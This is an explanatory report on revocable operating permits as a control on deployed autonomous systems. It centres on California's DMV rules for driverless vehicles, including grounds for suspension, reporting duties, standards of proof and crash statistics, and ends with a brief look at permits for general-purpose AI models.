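# Revocable operating permits as a control on deployed AI systems

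## What a revocable operating permit is

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from every freeway in the state because they had kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo continued to operate on ordinary streets. The ban lasts until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

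A revocable operating permit is official permission to run a system in public, valid only while the operator keeps to its conditions. Waymo, for example, needs continuing permission from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run. California's main example is the deployment permit, which lets a manufacturer offer driverless vehicles to the public; separate permits cover testing. Under the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules adopted in April 2026, a deployment permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer surrenders it.

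Each permit limits a system to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which it may drive itself. Mercedes-Benz, for instance, may run its system on certain California freeways during the day at up to 40 miles per hour, but not in heavy fog or a snowstorm.

A regulator can withdraw some or all of this permission. A restriction narrows where, when or how the system may run, for example by allowing fewer cars, fewer kinds of road or shorter hours, or by requiring a person on board. A suspension withdraws the whole permission temporarily, until the regulator is satisfied that the operator has corrected the fault. A revocation withdraws the whole permission with no end date. Reinstatement is the regulator's decision to restore any permission it withdrew.

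In California, suspension and revocation differ less than the words suggest. Under the 2026 rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles must lift either one once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has dealt with the deficiency. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, uses both words for the same event, saying on one page that the robotaxi company Cruise had its permit "revoked" and on another that the permit was "suspended".

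### How it differs from other controls

A fine leaves the system running, so a rich enough company can treat it as a cost of business. California relies little on fines for driverless cars. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice has no set penalty, so any force it has comes from the power to revoke the manufacturer's permit. The California State Assembly found it unclear what the DMV would do with such a notice.

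A recall requires a manufacturer to fix a safety defect, which for driverless cars often means updating the software, but it does not remove permission to operate. A crash in October 2021 led to both a recall and the loss of a permit. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign seconds after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The DMV took away the company's permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, handled the crash as a recall of three vehicles. It accepted the corrected code as a sufficient remedy and saw no need to take the vehicles off the road permanently.

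During a lawsuit, the disputed activity usually continues unless a judge orders a halt. With a one-time approval, the regulator examines a product before launch but has little power over it afterwards. California's DMV applies much the same test before and after launch. It grants a deployment permit only if satisfied that the autonomous vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, and it can act against the permit later if it finds such a risk.

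A revocable operating permit lets the regulator stop an activity first and argue about fault later. In a lawsuit over a dangerous product, by contrast, the public usually bears the risk while the parties argue. Under a permit, the operator loses business during the dispute, so it has a strong incentive to produce evidence quickly. California barred Waymo from freeways without anyone having to prove in court that its cars couldn't handle construction zones and emergency scenes. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that Waymo would have to prove they could before returning to the freeways.

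The DMV needs a legal ground for every order. In ordinary cases it must give 30 days' written notice, during which the manufacturer can ask for a hearing. It can act immediately only for listed reasons, the broadest of which is an imminent hazard.

### The case for and against

The main argument for making permits revocable is that much of the harm appears only in use. A manufacturer must complete 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads before applying to deploy an ordinary passenger car. Waymo's cars covered 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, by the California State Assembly's figures, or more than 50,000 miles a day. A fault that occurs on average once in a million miles has about a one-in-twenty chance of appearing during the required test, but a fleet of Waymo's size would meet it nearly twice a month.

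Other faults depend on the size of the fleet. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic signals on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. One test car stopped at a dead signal is only a nuisance, so no amount of testing with a few cars would have shown how a whole fleet affects a city. Repairs can also fail in use. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the November order against Waymo came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May.

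The operator also holds most of the evidence, including where each car stopped and what its sensors recorded. The regulator relies on what the operator or the public reports. The DMV used to learn of stalled driverless cars from social media and news reports. San Francisco's transportation authority tried to track them through emergency calls. It warned in January 2023 that it was probably seeing only a fraction of them, since most reports came late at night when few people were around.

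In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company, when showing video of the crash, had paused it before the dragging began. A regulator that can revoke a permit can make honest reporting a condition of keeping it, which gives it leverage that a regulator whose power ends at approval mostly lacks.

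One objection is that the regulator's power could be arbitrary. The 2026 rules let the DMV act for "any other reason" that gives it good cause to find an unreasonable risk, and they do not set a number of crashes or injuries at which a risk becomes unreasonable. If a manufacturer contests an order, the hearing officer is the DMV's director or an employee the director appoints.

The DMV has enforced its rules less severely than their wording suggests. By June 2026 it had acted against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise. This may be largely because the older rules gave it no measure milder than suspension. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire truck, the DMV negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet because it had no power to order one. With less severe measures available, it will probably act more often.

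Investors similarly complain that years of spending can lose their value because of an official's finding. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, its owner General Motors stopped funding it, and the robotaxi service did not come back. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the lost permit and how much to the crash and the company's handling of it. But a permit may also help companies win customers. In a 2026 poll by the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. This shows support for safety standards in general, and only indirectly for a power to withdraw permission.

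The objection that deserves most attention is that ordering driverless cars off the road could make people less safe. Around 40,000 people die in vehicle collisions in the United States each year. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do, such an order returns passengers to the more dangerous option, and some of them will be hurt. The crash reports that NHTSA has collected since 2021 list 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals cannot show which is safer without the miles driven and a matching figure for human drivers on the same roads.

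A fleet of self-driving cars may be safer than human drivers overall and still endanger road crews in one setting. This seems to me more a reason to keep orders narrow than a reason to reject revocable permits. It is the strongest reason not to suspend every car because of a fault on one type of road.

### Who decides what in California

Three agencies share control of driverless taxis, and permission from one does not replace permission from another. The DMV issues permits for the vehicles, deciding whether a manufacturer's cars may use public roads without a driver, and where and under what conditions.

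The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues the permits for carrying passengers. Under a 2018 decision, companies that hold its charter-carrier permits can pilot free passenger service in automated vehicles. A 2020 decision, which CPUC (2026) describes as building on the earlier one and on the DMV's permits, sets the terms for charging fares. When the DMV issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo in September 2021, it announced that the companies could now sell automated services but also needed the CPUC's authorization for paid passenger rides (California DMV, 2021).

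The two agencies act on separate schedules. On November 21, 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's permitted territory to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). The Commission approved a Waymo filing under its own passenger-service program almost nine months later, on August 14, 2026. One agency can also seek to restrict a company soon after the other has expanded its permission. The incidents that led the DMV to seek a smaller Cruise fleet in August 2023 began days after the Commission had approved round-the-clock commercial service. However, a DMV suspension is enough to stop a driverless taxi service, because a company cannot use its permission to carry passengers if its vehicles are not allowed to drive.

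NHTSA collects crash reports from across the country, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls, but it does not issue the permits under which robotaxis operate in California. In 2023 it opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard, and it closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Manufacturers must send the California DMV a copy of any federal defect report on the day they file it, and the DMV can immediately suspend vehicles affected by an open recall of the driving system.

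Cities have no permit of their own to withdraw, so San Francisco's transportation authority could only ask the Commission to reject Waymo's request for citywide commercial service. Local emergency officials have since gained a smaller power to keep cars out of an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that these officials can now declare a temporary closed zone, and that manufacturers must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of being notified.

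### From the 2012 statute to the 2026 rules

California's Legislature passed SB 1298 in 2012, allowing drivers to test automated vehicles on public roads under certain conditions. The DMV issued its testing rules in 2014. New rules in April 2018 allowed deployment, as well as testing with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo received the first driverless testing permit that October, as Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reported.

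Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only leave a permit alone, suspend it or revoke it. The rules of April 28, 2026, also let it impose restrictions on such things as fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions. They require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy. The application must include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use. The rules also ended the ban on heavy automated trucks, which must complete 500,000 test miles at each stage. InsideEVs reported that the first truck-testing permits went to Aurora and Kodiak, both with a safety driver on board. The rules took twenty months to go from first draft to final text, and during that time the DMV had no option between leaving a permit alone and suspending it.

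Fewer companies hold permits at each successive stage. In late October 2026, California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies with permits to test with a driver. In early November, six companies had permits to test without one, and four had deployment permits: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. The Mercedes-Benz system still requires a human in the driver's seat.

California used to have many more companies testing autonomous vehicles. Streetsblog California's *DMV to allow testing of autonomous light duty trucks on CA roads* (2019) counted 65 companies with testing permits in December 2019, and only Waymo could test without a driver. California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle testing permit holders* (2025) shows that by March 2025, 30 companies could test with a driver, six could test without one, and three could deploy. Zoox has since gained permission to deploy, so what happened to Cruise has not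 deterred every company from seeking a permit that the state can revoke.

### General-purpose AI models

A driverless car is convenient to license because it does one job, on public roads, for an operator the regulator knows. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can be used for many tasks and built into many products. Some are hosted models, which run on computers belonging to the provider or a cloud company, so one of those companies can cut off access. Others are open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and a regulator cannot recall the copies already released.

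Withdrawing a hosted model is at least physically possible. It is harder to say whether a regulator can make withdrawal work like a permit, with conditions known in advance, evidence good enough to act on, an order narrow enough to spare harmless uses, and a way for the model to return to service. The boundary of such an order is much less obvious for a model that one company sells to hospitals, programmers and schoolchildren than it was for a freeway ban.

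## Setting the conditions and the reporting duties

In California, the manufacturer writes most of the conditions that the DMV later enforces. Its application describes where and how its vehicles will drive, and the DMV approves or refuses that description, which gives it something definite to enforce. The DMV can suspend the permit immediately if, for example, the manufacturer deploys an automated function that it left out of its application or misrepresents anything about the system's safety.

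### The application

Under the California DMV deployment rules, a manufacturer must declare its vehicles' operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves. It must also list the conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as certain weather or kinds of road, and explain how a vehicle will react on meeting one. Finally, it must certify that it has designed the vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the domain. A car approved to drive itself only on city streets should therefore be unable to drive itself onto a freeway. A permit for an AI model would need a different kind of boundary, because limits based on roads and weather would not apply to it.

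Local authorities receive a list of the public roads the vehicles will use, the starting date and the hours of operation, but they have no vote on the permit.

The manufacturer also certifies that the system obeys traffic law, except where breaking a rule makes people safer, and that it meets current industry standards against cyber-attack. A driverless car needs remote staff who can monitor it over a backup network if the main one fails. Since July 2026, makers of lighter driverless vehicles have had to certify that they run an emergency phone line where someone who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds.

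Every vehicle must carry a recorder that stores its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the company must keep it for three years. The recording should show what the car detected before it hit something, but the required period ends at the impact. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the disputed part came afterwards, when the car dragged the pedestrian, so this rule alone would not have guaranteed a record of it.

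The largest part of the application is the description of the safety case. It must cover five areas:

- functional safety, or what happens when a part fails
- safety of the intended function, or what happens when every part works but the system misjudges the situation
- artificial intelligence safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the companion rules, adds 14 elements that the description must include. They include the expected fleet size, the communication delay between a car and its remote assistants, and the company's methods for investigating its own incidents.

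The manufacturer submits a description of this evidence and keeps most of the evidence. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which answers public comments on the rules, explains that the full evidence could be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV can hire outside experts to review what it receives. An expert can tell from a description whether the argument makes sense, but would need the underlying data, which the DMV can request, to tell whether the tests support it.

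California asks for much more than the federal government does. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that NHTSA has encouraged voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade. NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and manufacturers have tended to send general descriptions of their products.

### Test miles

A manufacturer of an ordinary driverless car must complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before it can test without one. It must then complete another 50,000 without a driver before it can apply to deploy the car. A system that will always need a person in the driver's seat skips the second stage. For vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour, each stage is 10,000 miles.

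Heavy trucks need 500,000 test miles with a driver and 500,000 without. Up to 400,000 miles at each stage can come from other states if the company supplies the same reports that California requires for in-state testing.

A fault that occurs once in a million miles has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing even in 100,000 miles. The company must drive those miles across the whole intended domain, so it cannot collect them all on one quiet road, but the deployment rules set no minimum for each kind of road or weather. The company submits the previous year's crash reports, records of hard braking, and records of either stranded cars or system failures. The DMV decides whether these show an unreasonable risk.

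### Changes that need a new approval

A manufacturer needs the DMV's approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- changing the level of automation
- adding a type of road
- adding a geographic area
- raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the approved figure
- changing the days or hours of operation
- adding a vehicle make or model
- removing a restriction listed on the permit

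Each application costs $3,275 and requires an updated safety case. The company must also complete at least 25,000 test miles for an ordinary car or 250,000 for a heavy truck.

Ordinary software updates are not on the list, so a company can replace the software that decides when a car brakes or changes lanes without asking the DMV, as long as the car keeps to its approved domain. The rules require companies to keep updating their systems to improve safety and to reflect changes in traffic law. A company applying for a testing permit must give the software version on each test car. The deployment rules have no similar requirement, so the DMV may learn which version a deployed car was running only when it asks about an incident.

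The DMV originally proposed that testing permits require companies to submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change to its core elements. Commenters objected that nobody could tell which changes were "material" and that documenting them all would be a burden. The department dropped the requirement and now receives a description of the safety case with an application or when it asks for one.

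The DMV could require notice of every update without requiring approval. Requiring approval could delay the repair of a car with a known fault, which is a good argument against it. A short notice would delay nothing, and it would help the department see whether a series of incidents began with a particular release.

The company gives its expected fleet size in the safety case, but adding more cars of an approved model is not one of the seven changes that require a new approval. This is a weakness if some faults, like the mass stoppage in San Francisco, become serious only when many cars share the same streets.

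### Reports after launch

Once vehicles are on the road, the company must send the DMV regular reports. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, sets this schedule:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Five-day, update and monthly reports | Same | Same |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
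| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, for systems that need a person ready to take over |

Crash reporting began when the rules took effect on April 28, 2026. Monthly reports began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Companies send the same crash report to NHTSA, and California will still require it even if the federal requirement ends. The DMV can use the mileage reports to compare companies by incident rate rather than total incidents, since larger fleets usually have more incidents.

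A hard-braking report covers any sudden stop or slowdown above a set force on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The California State Assembly briefing justifies collecting these reports by citing a published analysis in which 58% of crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. But a company stops filing hard-braking reports for cars once it deploys them.

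An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane that a driverless car cannot end by itself, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. The company must report where the car stopped and for how long, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck nearby. These reports should give the DMV a much better count of immobilizations than emergency calls and social media did.

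Many of the stops in the December 2025 blackout might still go unreported under this definition, because Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, according to the Assembly's briefing. A car that waits ten minutes at a dark traffic signal and then drives on by itself does not count as immobilized. It is less clear whether a car counts if a remote assistant told it to proceed, because the definition mentions only human driving or retrieval, while the required report lists an assistant's command as one way of moving the car.

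Companies also report on deployed cars less often than on test cars. If a deployed car blocked a street on July 1, 2026, the company did not have to include the incident in a report until September 30.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Under the 2018 rules, companies filed yearly reports on their test vehicles' disengagements, the times when the automated system switched off or a test driver took over. The DMV dropped these reports, saying they mixed dangerous failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. A company that told its test drivers to take over early could look worse than one whose drivers waited. Manufacturers opposed expanding the reports and argued that other measures were more closely tied to safety.

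The reports also covered only testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* notes that companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, so the figures left out the driverless taxis that most passengers used.

System-failure reports partly replace them. A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The company must report such a takeover even if a later simulation suggests that no crash would have happened.

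This removes many harmless takeovers from the count, but it may also remove some dangerous ones. Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading for a row of traffic cones. If every component was working as designed, the company might decide that there was no malfunction to report. The definition includes "degraded" performance, which could cover this case, but the company is the first to judge whether it does. According to the Assembly's briefing, the old definition included any takeover necessary for safety, so it would have covered this one. That definition was narrower than the DMV's description of the old reports suggests.

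### Police notices and information requests

The DMV does not have to rely entirely on companies' own reports. In 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, the state passed AB 1777, which created the police notices for traffic violations, formally called notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene.

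A company that receives a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance must send it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous to others. The DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that missing the deadline can lead to restriction, suspension or revocation.

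Police could begin issuing these notices on July 1, 2026, according to the DMV's rules and memo. The Assembly's briefing gives the date as January 1, but the department did not adopt the rules and the form until April 28.

After a traffic stop, the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation. The Assembly's briefing adds that police have no clear way to check whether the company did so. An officer who sees a violation but does not stop the car must send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. The rules also do not make clear when a company "receives" a notice that an officer leaves in an empty car.

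The DMV can ask about any incident by sending a preliminary information notice to get the basic facts or a request for information to get a fuller account. A credible complaint from the public or a post on social media is enough to justify a preliminary notice. The company must answer within a "reasonable time", which the DMV can shorten if it suspects an imminent hazard, and failure to answer is a ground for suspension. The DMV can ask for video, the software version, and information about any repairs and all similar incidents. Asking about similar incidents is especially useful because the DMV cannot tell from one police notice whether a violation was an isolated error.

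### From a police notice to a permit order

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, October 5, 2026, a driverless taxi runs a red light and a pedestrian has to jump out of the way. A police officer stops the car, marks a notice for priority review and leaves it with the registration papers. If leaving the notice there counts as receipt by the company, the company must send it to the DMV by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Without the priority mark, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday.

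The DMV sends a preliminary information notice. The rules list running a red light as an example of behavior that can justify a short deadline, so the department asks for an answer by Friday. The company reports eleven similar cases, all since a software update in September.

On Monday, October 12, the DMV concludes that the cars pose an unreasonable risk and gives the company 30 days' notice of a restriction, effective November 11. If the company receives the notice on October 12, it has until October 22 to ask for a hearing before the restriction begins. If it asks for one and the DMV has not decided by November 11, the restriction cannot take effect until the DMV decides.

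If the DMV finds an imminent hazard instead, the restriction can begin on October 12. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request.

On the ordinary schedule, the cars can keep operating for more than five weeks between the red light and the restriction. The company might fix the software sooner, but the notice alone does not require it to. The DMV could also take no action, since the rules set no threshold for how many police notices should lead to an investigation.

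### Objections to the rules

The California DMV published its proposed rules in April 2025 and revised them twice after public comments. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that manufacturers, consumer and privacy advocates, and local transportation agencies attended a hearing in San Francisco that June.

Several of the changes reduced companies' paperwork. The DMV dropped requirements that companies explain the cause of every hard-braking event and that heavy-truck companies submit every route they would use. It also decided not to require a permit for each remote assistant, because assistants advise a car without driving it and often change jobs. Companies still have to train assistants and keep records on them.

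According to Inside Global Tech, the DMV kept the safety case requirement despite commenters' objection that it demanded more than the industry's own standard, UL 4600. Companies also worried that outside reviewers would expose their trade secrets. The DMV replied that reviewers' contracts would require confidentiality and that public-records law already protects such information. Companies can also mark trade secrets in their submissions and provide a redacted version for public release.

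The DMV dropped the explanations of braking events and the updates to the safety case, saying it could ask for the details when it needed them. This saves companies from writing many reports that nobody may read. But the department has to notice a problem before it can ask about it, which will be hardest for faults that have not yet caused a crash, a blocked street or a police notice.

Local transportation agencies, accessibility advocates and makers of automated shuttles also asked the DMV to exempt small public-transport vehicles from its ban on carrying passengers in heavier automated vehicles. The department agreed to exempt vehicles under 14,001 pounds that carry no more than 15 people and operate with a public body or a private nonprofit university. In return, the manufacturer must send the DMV any highway patrol inspection report within 30 business days of receiving it.

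## Deciding when the evidence is enough

A police notice, a crash report or a video on social media can prompt the California DMV to ask questions. But to act against a permit, the department must find one of the grounds in section 228.24 of the deployment rules. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists ten grounds that require 30 days' notice and nine that allow an immediate order. The department "may" act on any of them, so it can find a ground and still leave the permit alone.

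### The grounds in California

| Kind of ground | After 30 days' notice | Immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Bad performance | Unreasonable risk | Imminent hazard |
| Dishonesty | Incorrect or misleading information in any submission | Misrepresenting the driving system's safety; deploying automated functions left out of the application |
| Paperwork and other duties | Inadequate insurance; unreported changes; unanswered information requests; any other breach of the statute or the deployment rules | None |
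| Action by another agency, or against another license | Federal out-of-service order; suspended motor carrier permit; federal transit order | The same three, plus an open recall of the driving system, a federal finding that the system disables required safety equipment, or loss of the company's manufacturer or distributor license |

Three grounds, which mostly concern trucks and transit vehicles, appear in both lists, so the DMV can choose whether to give notice.

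The DMV can never issue an immediate order solely because a company failed to answer an information request, so a company with something to hide might prefer silence to a false answer. The DMV could still act at once if the evidence it already had showed an imminent hazard.

With 30 days' notice, the DMV can act on any "incorrect or misleading" submission, including an honest mistake by a contractor. The corresponding ground for an immediate order is misrepresentation, which is narrower. The rules do not define the term, and a company could argue that it means a deliberate falsehood.

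The unreasonable-risk ground refers to the conduct of autonomous vehicle "testing", although the section governs deployment permits. This looks like a drafting error, and the imminent-hazard ground correctly refers to deployment. A taxi company could argue that the unreasonable-risk ground does not cover cars already in service. A hearing officer would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the DMV with no ordinary ground for acting on a deployed car's dangerous driving unless the car had also broken another rule.

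The 2018 rules, set out in California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, listed four grounds for acting against a permit with notice, none of them directly about dangerous driving. For bad performance, the DMV could suspend the permit immediately if it determined that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation". The rules did not say how likely or how severe an injury had to be. The DMV cited this ground and misrepresentation against Cruise in 2023. The 2026 rules added a slower process for bad performance and set a stricter test for immediate suspension.

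### What makes a hazard imminent

The companion testing rules, also published as California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, define an imminent hazard as an operating condition that creates a "substantial likelihood" of a severe injury, or of making one worse, before the department can finish investigating. This definition applies to deployment too. The DMV said in its statement of reasons that the ground "aligns with thresholds" used by the US Department of Transportation.

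The DMV does not have to wait for an injury. Paoletto reported Waymo's emphasis that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had caused no injuries or collisions. This is relevant to how likely a severe injury was, but it does not rule out an imminent hazard. Three Waymo cars had entered an active closure there, and a car among road workers could severely injure someone next time.

The length of the investigation also matters. Suppose a fault causes one severe injury per 10 million miles, and the fleet drives 60,000 miles a day. The chance of at least one severe injury is about 6% during a ten-day investigation and about 45% during a 100-day one. The same fault could therefore be an imminent hazard in a large fleet but not a small one, or during a long investigation but not a short one. The rules don't define a "substantial" likelihood as a percentage, so the DMV would have to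 defend its own judgment.

This gives the DMV a questionable advantage, since an understaffed department that investigates slowly can more easily justify acting at once. It would help if each immediate order stated how long the investigation should take and why the department could not finish it sooner.

### The triggers in Texas and Britain

Texas sets a different test for companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, the Department of Motor Vehicles must find both that a vehicle is not in "safe operational condition" and that its operation endangers the public. Operation endangers the public if it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The bill uses the Texas criminal law definition of serious bodily injury, which covers death, a substantial risk of death, serious permanent disfigurement, and the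 long-term loss or impairment of part of the body.

The Texas department must then send the company a summary of its evidence and allow a reasonable time to correct the fault. If the company fixes the fault and certifies the fix, the department does not suspend its authorization. The department can suspend an authorization immediately only when the company has failed to update its documents or supply current ones, so it must follow the slower process even when a car is dangerous.

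The Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced on June 2 that enforcement had begun and that the public could file complaints about serious safety concerns online. Complaints may help the department find a fault sooner, but they do not shorten the time it must give the company to correct the fault.

Britain's test is broader. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) allows the government to change, suspend or withdraw an authorization without the company's agreement on any of three grounds:

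- the vehicle does not meet, or has not met, a requirement of its authorization
- it has committed a traffic infraction
- it can no longer drive itself safely and legally in all the places and circumstances that the authorization covers

A car running a single red light could satisfy the second ground, without any finding about injuries. The Act measures safety against an "acceptably safe standard", and the principles for applying that standard must be designed to make cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is demanding because the average driver is not always careful or competent.

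The government can also suspend an authorization if it suspects that one of these grounds exists and intends to investigate. This suspension must end when the investigation does, unless the government needs a little longer to act on its findings.

These British powers have had little chance to work in practice. The UK Parliament procedures for using them were not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that a separate system of permits for automated passenger services came into force on May 15, 2026.

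Suppose three driverless taxis enter a closed work zone and hit nobody. The British government could act if entering the zone broke a traffic law. California could act immediately if it found that a severe injury was substantially likely to occur before it could finish investigating. Texas would need to find that serious bodily injury was likely, and would then have to give the company time to correct the fault. California's approach seems the most sensible for an emergency, but Britain's lets the government act openly on a suspicion instead of having to present it as a finding.

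### Who has to prove what

A manufacturer has to satisfy the DMV to get a permit or to get one back. The DMV has to establish a ground for taking a permit away.

The deployment rules do not say how strong the DMV's proof must be. Under California's general rules of evidence, the side making a claim must prove it, normally by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Some license cases require clear and convincing evidence, meaning the claim is highly probable.

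California courts have mostly set the standard of proof by the kind of license. In *Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance* (1982), an appeal court required clear and convincing evidence to suspend or revoke a doctor's license. In *San Benito Foods v. Veneman* (1996), a preponderance of the evidence was enough against a food processor, and *Imports Performance v. Department of Consumer Affairs* (2011) applied the same lower standard to a car repair and smog-check business. Doctors must complete long training and pass examinations, and losing the license can end a career, whereas a business license usually involves no comparable personal qualification.

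A driverless-vehicle permit looks more like a business license, so a preponderance of the evidence is probably enough. A manufacturer could argue for a higher standard because the permit required years of engineering and at least 100,000 test miles. But those are investments by a company, and the doctors' cases depended on a person's right to practice a profession. No appeal court appears to have decided the question for driverless cars.

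Under the preponderance standard, the DMV must show that a risk exists, but it doesn't have to show that an injury will probably happen. Suppose engineers agree that a braking fault gives the fleet a 10% chance of killing someone this month. The risk is established even though a death is unlikely, and the department could justifiably call that risk unreasonable.

The source of the evidence also matters. California's Administrative Procedure Act, which fills gaps in the DMV's hearing rules, allows hearsay to support other evidence, but if the company objects in time, hearsay alone cannot support a finding unless a civil court would admit it. A news article about a stalled taxi can therefore justify an information request but would be weak evidence at a hearing. The company's own crash reports and answers are much stronger, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it.

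The hearing is limited to the grounds in the two lists. A company can argue that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, but not that the order will cost it too much money. If that cost matters, the DMV has to consider it when deciding whether to issue the order.

The UK Act puts more of the burden on the company, which must satisfy the tribunal on appeal that the government was wrong, for example because the alleged traffic infraction did not occur. If the government suspended the authorization on suspicion, the company must show that the decision was unreasonable or that the government made a procedural error, even if the suspicion later proves mistaken.

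### Why crash rates seldom settle the matter

It is hard to judge from crash rates whether cars are dangerous, because deaths are so rare that even a large fleet produces little evidence about them.

If a fleet drives *n* miles and deaths happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths is *e* to the power −*rn*, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with a true rate above 3/*n* would therefore have a more than 95% chance of at least one death. When a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on its death rate.

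NHTSA estimated that the United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. For a fleet with no deaths to bring its upper bound down to that rate, it would need to drive:

3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles

Even if Waymo's 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 had included no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 4.9 per 100 million miles, about four times the national rate. At its average pace over that period, Waymo would need about eleven years to reach 250 million miles. A larger fleet would get there sooner, but its software would keep changing before then.

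A regulator that suspects a fleet is worse than human drivers faces the same shortage of evidence. At the national rate, 61.5 million miles would produce 0.74 deaths on average. A fleet exactly as safe as the national average would still have two or more deaths, enough to look alarming, about 17% of the time. It would have three or more only about 4% of the time, but few people would accept a permit system that waited for a third death.

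The comparison is also imperfect because the national rate includes deaths on rural highways and deaths involving motorcycles, drunk drivers and old cars, while robotaxis are mostly newer cars operating in cities. Another problem is how to count a death in a collision between a robotaxi and another vehicle. The national rate counts that death once and divides by the miles driven by all vehicles. If the regulator counts every fatal crash involving a robotaxi, whoever caused it, it needs a figure for human drivers that counts crashes in the same way.

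More common events, such as minor injuries, red-light violations and entries into work zones, provide enough data sooner, but it is hard to know how often they lead to severe injuries. A car that stops just past the first traffic cone and one that drives through a group of workers might both count as work-zone entries.

### Testing a pattern of incidents

Suppose the DMV expects two work-zone incursions in a quarter, based on the fleet's earlier record and mileage, and the company reports six. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events happen independently at a constant average rate. With two expected, the chance of exactly *k* incursions is *e*⁻² × 2*ᵏ* / *k*!. Adding the chances of zero to five gives 98.3%, so the chance of six or more is about 1.7%.

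Six incursions would therefore be surprising if nothing had changed. The chance that the cars are as safe as before also depends on how likely a new fault was before anyone saw the count, so it is not necessarily 1.7%.

The result depends heavily on the expected number. If the correct figure is three, the chance of six or more rises to 8.4%. The DMV will rarely know the figure exactly. If it expected two because the fleet had four incursions over the previous two quarters, with the same mileage each quarter, a test that allows for the uncertainty in both periods puts the chance at 7.7%.

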